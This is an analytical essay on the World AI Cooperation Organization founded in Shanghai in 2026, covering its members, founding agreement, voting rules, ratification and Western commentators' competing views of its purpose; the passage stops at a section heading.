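# Western analysts' assessments of what the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is for

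## What was founded in Shanghai, and who joined

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) and its global governance. China proposed the organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. More countries have signed since, and in November 2026 the Chinese government put the number of founding members at 38.

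Western commentators disagree about what WAICO is for. Some think it is largely a show. Others see it as a way for China to shape how countries use AI without any legal power over them, a channel for Chinese AI models, or a repeat of China's conduct at sea. They all rely on the same fairly small set of facts about who signed, when, and what China offered, and some accounts get those facts slightly wrong.

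### From a speech to a treaty

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO, a treaty organisation, on 26 July 2025 at the similarly named World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. China has held WAIC every year since 2018, and ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries took part in 2025. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Li already had Shanghai in mind for WAICO's headquarters. Bu, Chen and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, that no country had formally announced membership before the day of the signing.

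Trivium China's *China proposes World AI Cooperation Organization at WAIC* (2025) placed the proposal in the context of Beijing's efforts over several years to position itself as a global leader on AI governance. In 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president, had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, treats two of those principles as the most important for WAICO. One is respect for national sovereignty when countries deploy AI. The other is the development of AI as a global public good, under the United Nations, so that poorer countries do not fall further behind.

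Xi took up Li's proposal in person on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit. Xi hoped the organisation would supply public goods on AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards (agreed specifications for building, testing and connecting products). Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 17 June 2026 that China was speeding up its preparations and that all parties were welcome to join.

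The signing followed a month later, on the eve of the 2026 conference and ten days short of a year after Li's speech. Wang signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names five of the other signers: deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the Russian president's office. Cameroon sent its minister of posts and telecommunications, according to ART's *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO*.

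António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. The next day he praised WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is not a UN agency. The agreement describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

### The members

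SESEC published a full list of signatories in August 2026, separating the countries that signed at the ceremony from those that signed at the end of July.

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
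| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The first column adds up to 29, which matches reports from the time. Bu and colleagues counted ten African and twelve Asian signatories and listed Russia separately. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese outlet Caixin, named eight of the same countries, including Ethiopia and Cameroon. Lesotho Tribune's *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026) and Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) confirm two more entries, Lesotho and Brazil.

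The list includes no member of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada) and none of the 27 European Union countries. India is also absent, which stands out because the other members of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation are well represented. BRICS is the club of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a Eurasian security and economic bloc. Of the ten states that belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2025, only India has not signed.

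Seven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had signed by the end of July, but Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand had not, even though Thailand's leader came to Shanghai for the conference. Attending was a much smaller commitment than signing. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

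Of the 29 original signatories, 26 can be described as countries of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, if China counts as a developing country, as it describes itself. The 26 also include the four Central Asian republics, whose status is debatable. Some commentators apply the label to all 29, which is roughly right for the membership as a whole, but it does not fit Belarus, Serbia, which is a candidate for European Union membership, or Russia, which is an important exception. The Shanghai Municipal Government described the signatories as coming from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe.

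The eight later signatures came over two days. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the next day at a group meeting attended by Liu, and that the ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania also signed that day. Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Embassy diplomats signed for the other six countries, including a chargé d'affaires (an ambassador's stand-in) for Vietnam.

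That brought the total to 37 countries. SESEC reports an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate seems high, since national figures add up to roughly 3.3 billion people, about two fifths of humanity. China alone accounts for 1.4 billion of them.

By November the count had gone up by one. China's planning agency gave it as 38 at a press conference on 3 November, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated the figure six days later, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), a report for Xinhua, the state news agency. Guo called all 38 "founding members", a label that in July had applied to the 29 countries at the ceremony. He did not name the thirty-eighth country, and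 its identity remains unclear. As of early December 2026, 38 is the latest figure. Any claim about which countries are absent therefore rests on the 37 known names, although a G7 government's signature would almost certainly have been noticed.

"Member" is a slightly premature term. A country that signs a treaty is a signatory, and the treaty binds it only once it ratifies, or formally consents under its own procedures. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, and 曹 and 孙 quote Guo as saying that China was the first country to do so. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. In the same November statements, Chinese officials still spoke of bringing the organisation into operation.

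### What Xi said and what Xi promised

The conference opened on 17 July, the day after the signing, with a speech by Xi. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, noted for the German broadcaster DW that this was Xi's first appearance there in person. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, the official English version of the address, called the creation of WAICO "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South". Most of the speech, though, concerned AI in general, and two passages bear on terms that come up constantly in the debate over WAICO.

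In the first passage, Xi complained, without naming a country, about "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and asked countries to oppose this and the placing of one country's security above that of others. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) described this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and reported it in the context of American curbs on China's access to technology. Fortune (2026) also reported that people see WAICO as a response to the United States.

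Washington has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the source of the silicon in computer chips. The rationale for such a grouping is that no country makes advanced chips alone. Different countries supply the minerals, the manufacturing machines and the factories, and a break anywhere in the chain can halt production. Pax Silica therefore focuses on the physical inputs to AI and on who can be relied on to supply them. WAICO's agreement is mostly about sharing the technology and coordinating the rules for it, so the two are less alike than talk of rival blocs suggests.

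In the second passage Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". WAICO's functions under its founding agreement also include work on an open-source ecosystem. In practice, much of this involves open-weight models. An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. A company with a closed model keeps those numbers on its own computers and sells access, so it can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot switch off copies that others have already downloaded.

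That independence is limited, because running a large model still takes chips, electricity and expertise. "Open-weight" is also a narrower term than "open-source" in the strict sense. A developer can release the weights but keep the training data and code private, so users can run and alter the model without being able to see how it was trained.

The concrete promises come near the end of the speech. Xi announced that over the next five years China would:

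- provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes;
- develop international centres for cooperation on AI applications with six blocs, namely the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and CELAC, which brings together the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean;
- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI.

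Diplomats call all of this capacity building, meaning training, equipment and advice that help a country use or regulate a technology. The training places average a thousand a year for the whole developing world. Xi gave no budget for any of the three promises, and did not name the 30 countries or say where the centres would be.

These promises are China's own, though accounts of the founding tend to treat them as part of WAICO because Xi made them in the same speech, a day after the signing. He offered the training to "developing countries" without requiring them to join WAICO, and the centres are to be set up with blocs that include many countries outside it, such as India, which belongs to two of the six. Nothing in the speech gives WAICO a part in running the courses, the centres or the weather system.

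## A lawyer's reading of the founding agreement

WAICO's powers and duties come from its founding agreement, not from promises China has made on its own. Magliveras, the law professor, published an analysis of the agreement on 24 August 2026. He starts from the rivalry between the United States and China, which he compares to the Cold War, and treats the power to set the world's norms for AI as one of the things they are competing for. (A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which may have no legal force.) He writes that WAICO is multilateral in form but "devised and so far executed by one state".

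His analysis covers nine of the agreement's seventeen or more articles. Shorter summaries by SESEC, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the RCC (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026) match it on most of the points they also cover. The RCC is a body through which former Soviet states coordinate their post and telecommunications.

### Purposes and functions

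Under Article 2, WAICO has four purposes. The first is to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all. The others are to expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the "AI divide" by giving more people access to the technology, and to deal collectively with AI's risks.

Almost any government could put its name to those aims. Article 3 is more specific, with six functions:

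- build a platform that matches supply with demand among the members;
- increase cooperation on capacity building;
- align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, promote interoperability (the ability of different makers' products to work together) and share best practices;
- strengthen cooperation on AI science and technology, and encourage joint work on an open-source ecosystem;
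- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the process at the UN;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Magliveras thinks these functions arguably overlap with the purposes. Most do, but the matching platform is new. For instance, one member government might want software that forecasts crop yields, and WAICO would connect it with another member whose companies sell it. SESEC links the platform to industrial cooperation and "AI+" initiatives, the Chinese term for adding AI to existing industries. So part of WAICO's job looks more like trade promotion than governance.

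The third function, to "align and coordinate" rules and standards, comes closest to rule-making. It means bringing closer together the rules and standards that members have already made, or are making, for themselves. RCC uses stronger wording, listing "harmonizing" technical standards and "ensuring" interoperability among the functions, while Magliveras says only that WAICO promotes interoperability. His wording is safer to rely on because he works through the agreement article by article, whereas RCC's page is a short news item.

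Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has its own series of resolutions on military uses. Article 3 restricts only WAICO's own work, so a member could obtain an image-recognition system for traffic cameras and later use it in its army. Magliveras describes no procedure for checking this.

### The Council and its votes

Article 5 creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council takes decisions and, as SESEC explains, the Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. It elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found no details of the chairperson's powers and presumes the Council will settle them in its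 rules of procedure.

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of all member states attend. It must first seek consensus, which in most international bodies means that no member formally objects. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting" to pass.

Magliveras calculates that if WAICO had its 29 original signatories as members, any 13 of them could carry a decision. The correct figure is 14. Two-thirds of 29 is 19⅓, so the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓, so a proposal needs 14 votes. He seems to have rounded down. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because the UN General Assembly and most similar bodies don't count abstaining members as voting, and two-thirds of 19 is 12⅔. But 13 is the threshold only in that case, and more abstentions would lower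 it further.

The result of this calculation changes as membership grows. The figures below assume that nobody abstains. The last row also assumes that all 38 founding members in China's November count have ratified.

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

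In a larger organisation, a decision can pass with the votes of about four-ninths of the members if only two-thirds attend and two-thirds of those vote for it. Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for any country, so on his account China has one vote, like Lesotho. Blocking a proposal at a full meeting of 38 would take 13 votes, so China would need twelve allies. This counts against the view that China controls WAICO through its voting rules, though a host government has other kinds of influence.

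Magliveras worries about what could happen if WAICO had only three members, the number of ratifications Article 15 requires for it to begin work. The quorum would be two, and he warns that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. This is true only if the other member present abstains. If both vote, a two-thirds majority requires both to vote yes. A government that opposed the proposal would presumably vote against it, so the possibility of a one-vote decision has little practical importance.

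His broader worry still holds after the correction. Any two of three members could meet and decide without the third, which would make WAICO in effect a bilateral arrangement and defeat the point of an international organisation. The Council also still has to adopt its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and a scale of contributions. If it did so with only a handful of members, countries that ratified later would join under working rules that others had already written.

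### Ratification so far

As of early December 2026, the agreement had probably not entered into force. Two of the three approvals it needs are public.

China approved the agreement first, in a one-sentence decision by its legislature on 6 November. Russia followed when its prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the agreement, as Kazakov reported for the Russian news site Vesti in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The decree, which instructs the foreign ministry to notify China, appeared on the government's legal portal on 18 November, according to the state news agency Sputnik in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

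The decree says "accept", while Magliveras writes of ratification. In Russia, parliament ratifies certain treaties by passing a law, and the government can accept others by decree. Under international law, a state can bind itself either way. Moscow is very unlikely to have chosen a route that the agreement does not recognise, so Russia very likely counts as the second of the three.

No third approval had come to light by early December, though a government could have approved the agreement without much publicity. Even after a state approves the agreement at home, its consent normally counts only from the day its formal notice reaches the depositary, the party that keeps the treaty's records. The Russian decree suggests that China has that role.

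Magliveras sees the low threshold as a trade-off, because it lets WAICO start early but leaves its future "in the balance" if the number of ratifications then fails to grow. Two approvals in four months is not slow compared with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which dates from September 2024 and, by Magliveras's account, had no ratifications by August 2026. But the two approvals came from China, which proposed WAICO, and Russia, one of China's closest partners, so they are weak evidence of how the other signatories will behave. Approvals from countries such as Indonesia, Brazil or Kenya would be better evidence of wide support.

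### Money and the way out

Members pay an annual contribution on a scale set by the Council. Article 9 bases that scale on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries, and countries in higher classes pay more. WAICO can also take a member's economic development and capacity to pay into account. Magliveras saw no obvious reason for choosing the postal model. It may appeal because nearly every country already has a class there, which would spare WAICO a dispute over how much each member owes.

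Besides members' contributions, WAICO may accept money from governments, other international organisations, corporations and individuals, provided that the Council approves it and it does not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. If he is wrong, a rich member such as China could give well beyond its assessed share. Magliveras mentions nobody outside the Council who would judge whether a donation distorts WAICO's purposes.

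The agreement also allows "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that WAICO may charge for services. Together with the matching platform, this means WAICO could earn money from projects it helps arrange and depend less on dues from members that cannot pay much.

Under Article 17, a member can leave simply by giving written notice with a departure date at least a year away. It must still meet the obligations it has already taken on, including unpaid contributions.

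### Could WAICO make binding rules?

The annual contribution is the clearest obligation WAICO can impose on its members. If consensus fails, the Council can set the scale of contributions by a two-thirds vote, so a member could have to pay an amount it voted against. The Council also decides on applications from new members, even though Article 10 opens membership to every state and sets no criteria. Both powers concern how the organisation is run.

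Magliveras describes no power to make a member adopt a technical standard or change its laws, to inspect AI systems, or to penalise a government that ignores the Council. This is strong evidence that the agreement grants no such powers, because he goes on to argue that WAICO might produce binding rules but cites no clause granting that power, which would have been his best support. It is not proof, because he does not discuss eight of the first seventeen articles.

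His argument begins with the UN. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on AI and in 2024 adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. It has also created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. None of this can produce "hard law", meaning rules that legally bind states, and Magliveras sees no discussion of a treaty to regulate AI. He believes that AI needs global regulation and that the UN has failed to supply it, so newcomers will try to take over the role.

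WAICO could be the newcomer. He suggests it could make hard law without a new treaty, by issuing legally binding principles and guidelines. He also implies, through rhetorical questions, that the UN could hardly leave a successful WAICO out of the Global Dialogue, and that WAICO's work would be bound to serve as one of the cornerstones if the UN ever asked its scientific panel to draft a legal instrument on AI.

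The argument is weak where it moves from guidelines to binding guidelines. When states let an organisation bind them, they normally put that power in writing. Under the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The World Health Organization's constitution lets its assembly adopt certain health regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. The functions in Article 3 of WAICO's agreement are to align, coordinate, promote and share. The Council does take "decisions", but a decision to publish guidelines on, say, testing medical AI would oblige the Secretariat to publish them without obliging Malaysia to follow them.

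There is a better legal argument that WAICO can bind its members, which Magliveras does not use, but it is also hard to sustain. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN has powers beyond those listed in its Charter where these are essential to its duties, and lawyers have since applied the idea to other organisations. One could argue that WAICO needs the power to bind its members in order to align their rules, but governments often align rules voluntarily, so the power is hardly essential. If Council decisions on AI rules were binding, the two-thirds vote would also allow a rule to be imposed on a government that had voted against it. That would be hard to reconcile with respect for national sovereignty, which SESEC lists among the principles WAICO upholds. Members could negotiate a separate binding treaty through WAICO, but each would be free to stay out.

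Magliveras also seems to assume that WAICO's rules will be binding when he explains why some states will never join. He writes that the European Union already has a mandatory regime in its AI Act of 2024. That would be an obstacle if WAICO's rules were also mandatory and conflicted with the Act. A forum for voluntary coordination doesn't create that conflict, so EU countries are probably absent more for political than legal reasons.

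The text supports the other half of his argument, that WAICO's work could enter UN talks, much more strongly. Two of the six functions are convergence with the UN process and cooperation with other international organisations. The scientific panel is an unlikely route, since the General Assembly set it up to assess evidence, not to draft law. The Global Dialogue is a likelier one because governments discuss AI governance there, and WAICO's members could bring a common position to it, whether or not that position was binding.

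## The view that WAICO is largely a show

WAICO cannot bind its members, which makes it easy to dismiss. Milev (2026), in *Waico and China's AI diplomacy*, an opinion piece for Singapore's *Business Times*, describes a "temptation in the West" to dismiss the founding "as theatre", though he names no one who holds this view. He points out that no G7 or EU country joined, but he rejects the view because he thinks WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any authority over them.

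### Who says so

No Western official, diplomat or analyst appears to have called WAICO a show on the record, or to have predicted outright that it will achieve nothing. Several have expressed milder doubts, usually alongside a warning.

Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at Trivium China, comes closest to calling WAICO largely a show, but she is reserving judgement. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, she wrote that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organisations had not been particularly successful. She will not believe that WAICO is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries signs. But she also finds this offer more attractive than most, since many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and are wary of institutions they did not help build.

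Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, comes closest to identifying who might dismiss WAICO as a show. She wrote that policymakers in Washington are "primed to dismiss" Xi's lines about respecting the diversity of civilisations. She was predicting how they would receive part of a speech, and she doesn't report any of them commenting on WAICO.

Two European commentators have doubts about WAICO but still take it seriously. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now, but adds that dismissing it would be harmful. His assessment appears in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia. András Hárs, a Hungarian lecturer in international law, gives several practical reasons for doubt in Ludovika's *WAICO emerges*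 (2026), but also calls WAICO's founding a landmark for AI regulation.

Washington think tanks have tended to take WAICO seriously or even fear it. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, written for the Hudson Institute, Cronin puts WAICO at the centre of a Chinese strategy that he thinks could trap countries more thoroughly than Chinese loans have. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says that China aims to build an alternative institutional structure for governing AI. In *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes that WAICO appears to be a response to Pax Silica. His scepticism is limited to how much autonomy countries will really gain by adopting Chinese models.

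Milev may still be right that it is tempting to dismiss WAICO as a show. People who think an organisation is trivial rarely write essays about it, and Hárs noticed that most media outlets barely covered the signing. But it is hard to document a view when the people who hold it mainly stay silent, and nobody has set out the theatre argument in enough detail for others to test it. The arguments for it therefore have to come from people who hold a weaker view.

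The US government's behaviour also doesn't fit well with the view that WAICO is largely a show. According to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2026), the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The letter warned them that they could not combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner while signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision for AI.

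The draft letter suggests that some people in Washington care who joins WAICO, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they expect WAICO to achieve anything. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* later reported that the department still had not sent the letter, and that the draft named neither China nor WAICO. The immediate worry also seems to have been Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals and was then the only country known to have joined both groupings. An official could fear losing Kazakh minerals while thinking very little of WAICO's programmes.

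### No power, or no effect?

Calling WAICO a show is close to correct if it means that the organization has no power over its members. The founding agreement appears to give the Council no means of changing a member's laws or punishing a government that ignores it. But it does not follow that WAICO will have no effect. Pax Silica is also non-binding, according to the Reuters report, yet American officials considered excluding countries from it to put pressure on them. The AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, are non-binding too, and EU legislators still drew heavily on the OECD's definition of an AI system when they wrote the AI Act.

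The claim that WAICO will have no effect therefore needs evidence of its own. The most obvious evidence is Milev's remark about the missing G7 and EU countries. Their absence would matter a lot if WAICO tried to write rules for the whole world. Rules on testing the most capable models, for example, would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies outside China have their headquarters. Their absence matters much less for training courses and weather software, because countries like Germany don't need WAICO to provide them.

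The American absence is also poor evidence about WAICO's quality, because the Trump administration would presumably have stayed out of a much better organisation too. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June, before the signing, that the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on any AI framework.

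Low membership among the countries WAICO was meant for is a better argument for the sceptics than the absence of G7 members. Hárs called the number of African signatories, then ten of 55 states, "surprisingly low" given China's presence on the continent, and suggested that it might mark the limit of Chinese influence or reflect caution. Three more African countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 13, still under a quarter. In Latin America and the Caribbean, five of CELAC's 33 members have signed. (The unidentified thirty-eighth signatory could add one to either figure.) Most governments in both regions have so far stayed out of an organisation that Xi presented as an answer to their call.

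The shortage of published plans is weaker evidence that WAICO is largely a show, and part of that complaint is already out of date. Hárs objected two days after the ceremony that the text of the agreement was not public, but Magliveras was able to analyse it in August. Bilal Habib Qazi, a research analyst in Islamabad, recalled in Asia Times (2026) that observers had found that the 2025 proposal also lacked detail. He counts the treaty, the headquarters and the 29 signatures as real progress since then, and regards delivery as the harder test.

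The remaining complaints concern money, staff and projects. In early August SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Veronika Blablová, writing in the CEIAS collection, noted that little was known about WAICO's funding or specific initiatives, and thought it mostly repackaged work that China already does with individual countries. On 9 November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. In the remarks that 曹 and 孙 reported, he gave no project, budget or starting date.

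However, WAICO's treaty has probably not entered into force, and until it does, WAICO has no working Council to adopt a programme or a budget. At this stage, a serious organisation would look much the same as an empty one. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin proposed watching over the following 90 days for WAICO's first substantive work programme and for any OECD member seeking observer status. Both depend on a Council, so 90 days was optimistic, but they are good signs to watch for. If WAICO still has no programme a year after its Council first meets, the view that it is largely a show will look much stronger.

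### A thousand training places a year

The 5,000 training places Xi promised (1,000 a year) are the easiest part of China's offer to measure. How generous they are depends on how many countries share them.

| Countries sharing the places equally | Places per country each year | Places per country over five years |
|---|---|---|
| The 29 original signatories | 34 | 172 |
| The 38 signatories in China's November count | 26 | 132 |
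| The 134 members of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN | 7 | 37 |

The first two rows include China, which is unlikely to take up places in its own scheme. Leaving it out raises the first annual figure from 34 to 36. The last row is the closest to Xi's offer, which was not limited to WAICO members.

All of these figures are tiny compared with the number of people who will need to use AI at work. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, so 34 trainees a year would make no visible difference to its workforce. But in Lesotho, which has a little over two million people, 172 trained civil servants might include most of those who will ever write or apply AI policy there. The value of the pledge thus depends on who gets the places and what training they receive. Xi did not specify whether a place means a seminar lasting a few days or a course lasting months.

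Xi's promise of 5,000 training places is modest by China's own standards. In 2024 he promised African countries 60,000 places across all subjects over three years, or 20,000 a year for one continent. The Next Web cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the 5,000 figure, but it comes from Xi's own speech, so the only real doubt is whether China will keep the promise.

Even training all 5,000 people would not settle the argument about WAICO, since China could do that without it. A sceptic could fairly call the training a Chinese aid programme that WAICO only makes look international. To rebut that, WAICO would have to do something China couldn't do as easily alone, such as getting members to pool their own money or recognise one another's safety tests.

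### The Strategist's essay and the treaty on space weapons

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published one of the sharper Western responses to WAICO on its commentary site, The Strategist. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) gives both a reason to dismiss WAICO and a reason to fear it.

The essay mainly argues that Beijing's AI diplomacy is largely self-serving. It says China wants to look like a responsible leader, but that its real aims are to catch up on the technology and to export illiberal values. On the first aim, it cites Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research because it needs them at this stage. It also describes Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security as brazen, because China itself has treated data, trade and rare earths as security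 matters.

On the second aim, the essay warns developing countries not to be fooled by offers of help. It argues that Xi's efforts are meant to spread rules and standards that ignore human and political rights. China already exports 5G equipment, drones and smart cars around the world, and the essay says democracies must not let it have the same success with AI. It ends by urging them to strengthen AI governance together before China can write the global rules.

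The essay offers less evidence for this part. It says that Xi's promises of training and cooperation centres have won some regional blocs over to China's vision, but the next sentence says it is too early to tell whether those blocs will endorse a Chinese version of the AI order. The second claim is safer, because Xi's announcement of the centres does not show that the recipients agree with China's politics.

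The essay calls WAICO's 29 signatures "an impressive achievement for China" but says its future remains to be seen. It suggests that China's efforts on AI governance may end up like the treaty to ban the placing of weapons in outer space, which China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries supported that treaty, and even some that wanted legally binding rules for space did not.

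The comparison is weak. China and Russia put their draft space treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-state forum in Geneva that works by consensus, so one member can stop negotiations from starting. The United States objected, partly because the draft had no system for checking compliance and did not cover weapons fired at satellites from the ground, and the treaty never opened for signature. WAICO did not need American consent and had 29 signatures on its first day, so it has already got further than the space treaty.

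The two texts also impose very different obligations. A state that joins a weapons ban gives up an option it might want in a war, and it gains little unless its rivals do the same. WAICO members take on an annual contribution and can leave with a year's notice. Kenya would benefit equally from training for its officials whether or not the United States is a member. Governments could easily reject a weapons ban and still join WAICO, even though both have the same two sponsors.

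The precedent would be relevant only if WAICO's members drafted AI rules meant to restrain everyone, including American companies. The country with the most to restrain would then refuse to accept them, as happened with the space treaty. The precedent therefore gives some reason to doubt that China can use WAICO to write a global rulebook, which is the main worry in the essay.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a closer comparison. In Ludovika, Hárs cites it as an example of China building parallel institutions where Western powers will not give up control of the existing ones. The bank opened in 2016 and has lent steadily since, which shows that China can found an international organisation that lasts. But it started with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany, France and Italy, and 100 billion dollars of authorised capital. WAICO has no G7 member and no announced budget.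 The comparison suggests that China is capable of making WAICO work but has so far put much less into it.

### The signatures since July

Those who dispute that WAICO is largely a show most often point to its growing membership. The Next Web, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that WAICO had gone from 29 signatories to 38 within about a month of its founding. The Chinese government's figure on 9 November was also 38, so all nine additions seem to have come in that first month or so, and the count then did not change for at least two months. Some governments may be waiting to see whether the agreement enters into force.

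The additions only partly provide the "broader range of countries" that Schaefer wanted. Vietnam has long disputed territory with China in the South China Sea, and Georgia is formally an EU candidate, so neither automatically follows Beijing. Iran and Sudan do less to widen the group. None of the eight known additions belongs to the OECD.

Signing is also easy. A government could have signed merely to please Beijing, and embassy diplomats provided six of the eight additional signatures. Brazil did consider the July ceremony important enough to send a minister, Esther Dweck, who appears in a photograph published with Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The signatures are good evidence that governments are interested in WAICO but weak evidence that it will do anything. Payments of the annual contribution by countries other than China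 and Russia would be much stronger evidence.

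## The argument that WAICO can shape AI use without formal authority

Eddie Milev, who rejects the "theatre" view, published his essay "The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club" in the *Business Times* on 20 October 2026. According to its subheading, WAICO "does not need authority to shape artificial intelligence use globally". Milev is manager and editorial lead of tech frontiers at Economist Enterprise, part of the group that publishes *The Economist*, according to his *Business Times* author page.

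He begins with the 26 September announcement of a US-China dialogue on AI, which suggests to him that both governments are making a practical effort to put guardrails around their technology war. He also takes Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security as a clear rebuke of American policy. He therefore sees WAICO as part of a rivalry in which the two governments are also talking to each other.

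A scholar writing for Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, has proposed a version of WAICO with formal authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The scholar cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and report what they find, as a precedent. WAICO's founding agreement appears to give it no inspectors, so its influence would have to come from what governments choose to copy.

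### How a practice could spread

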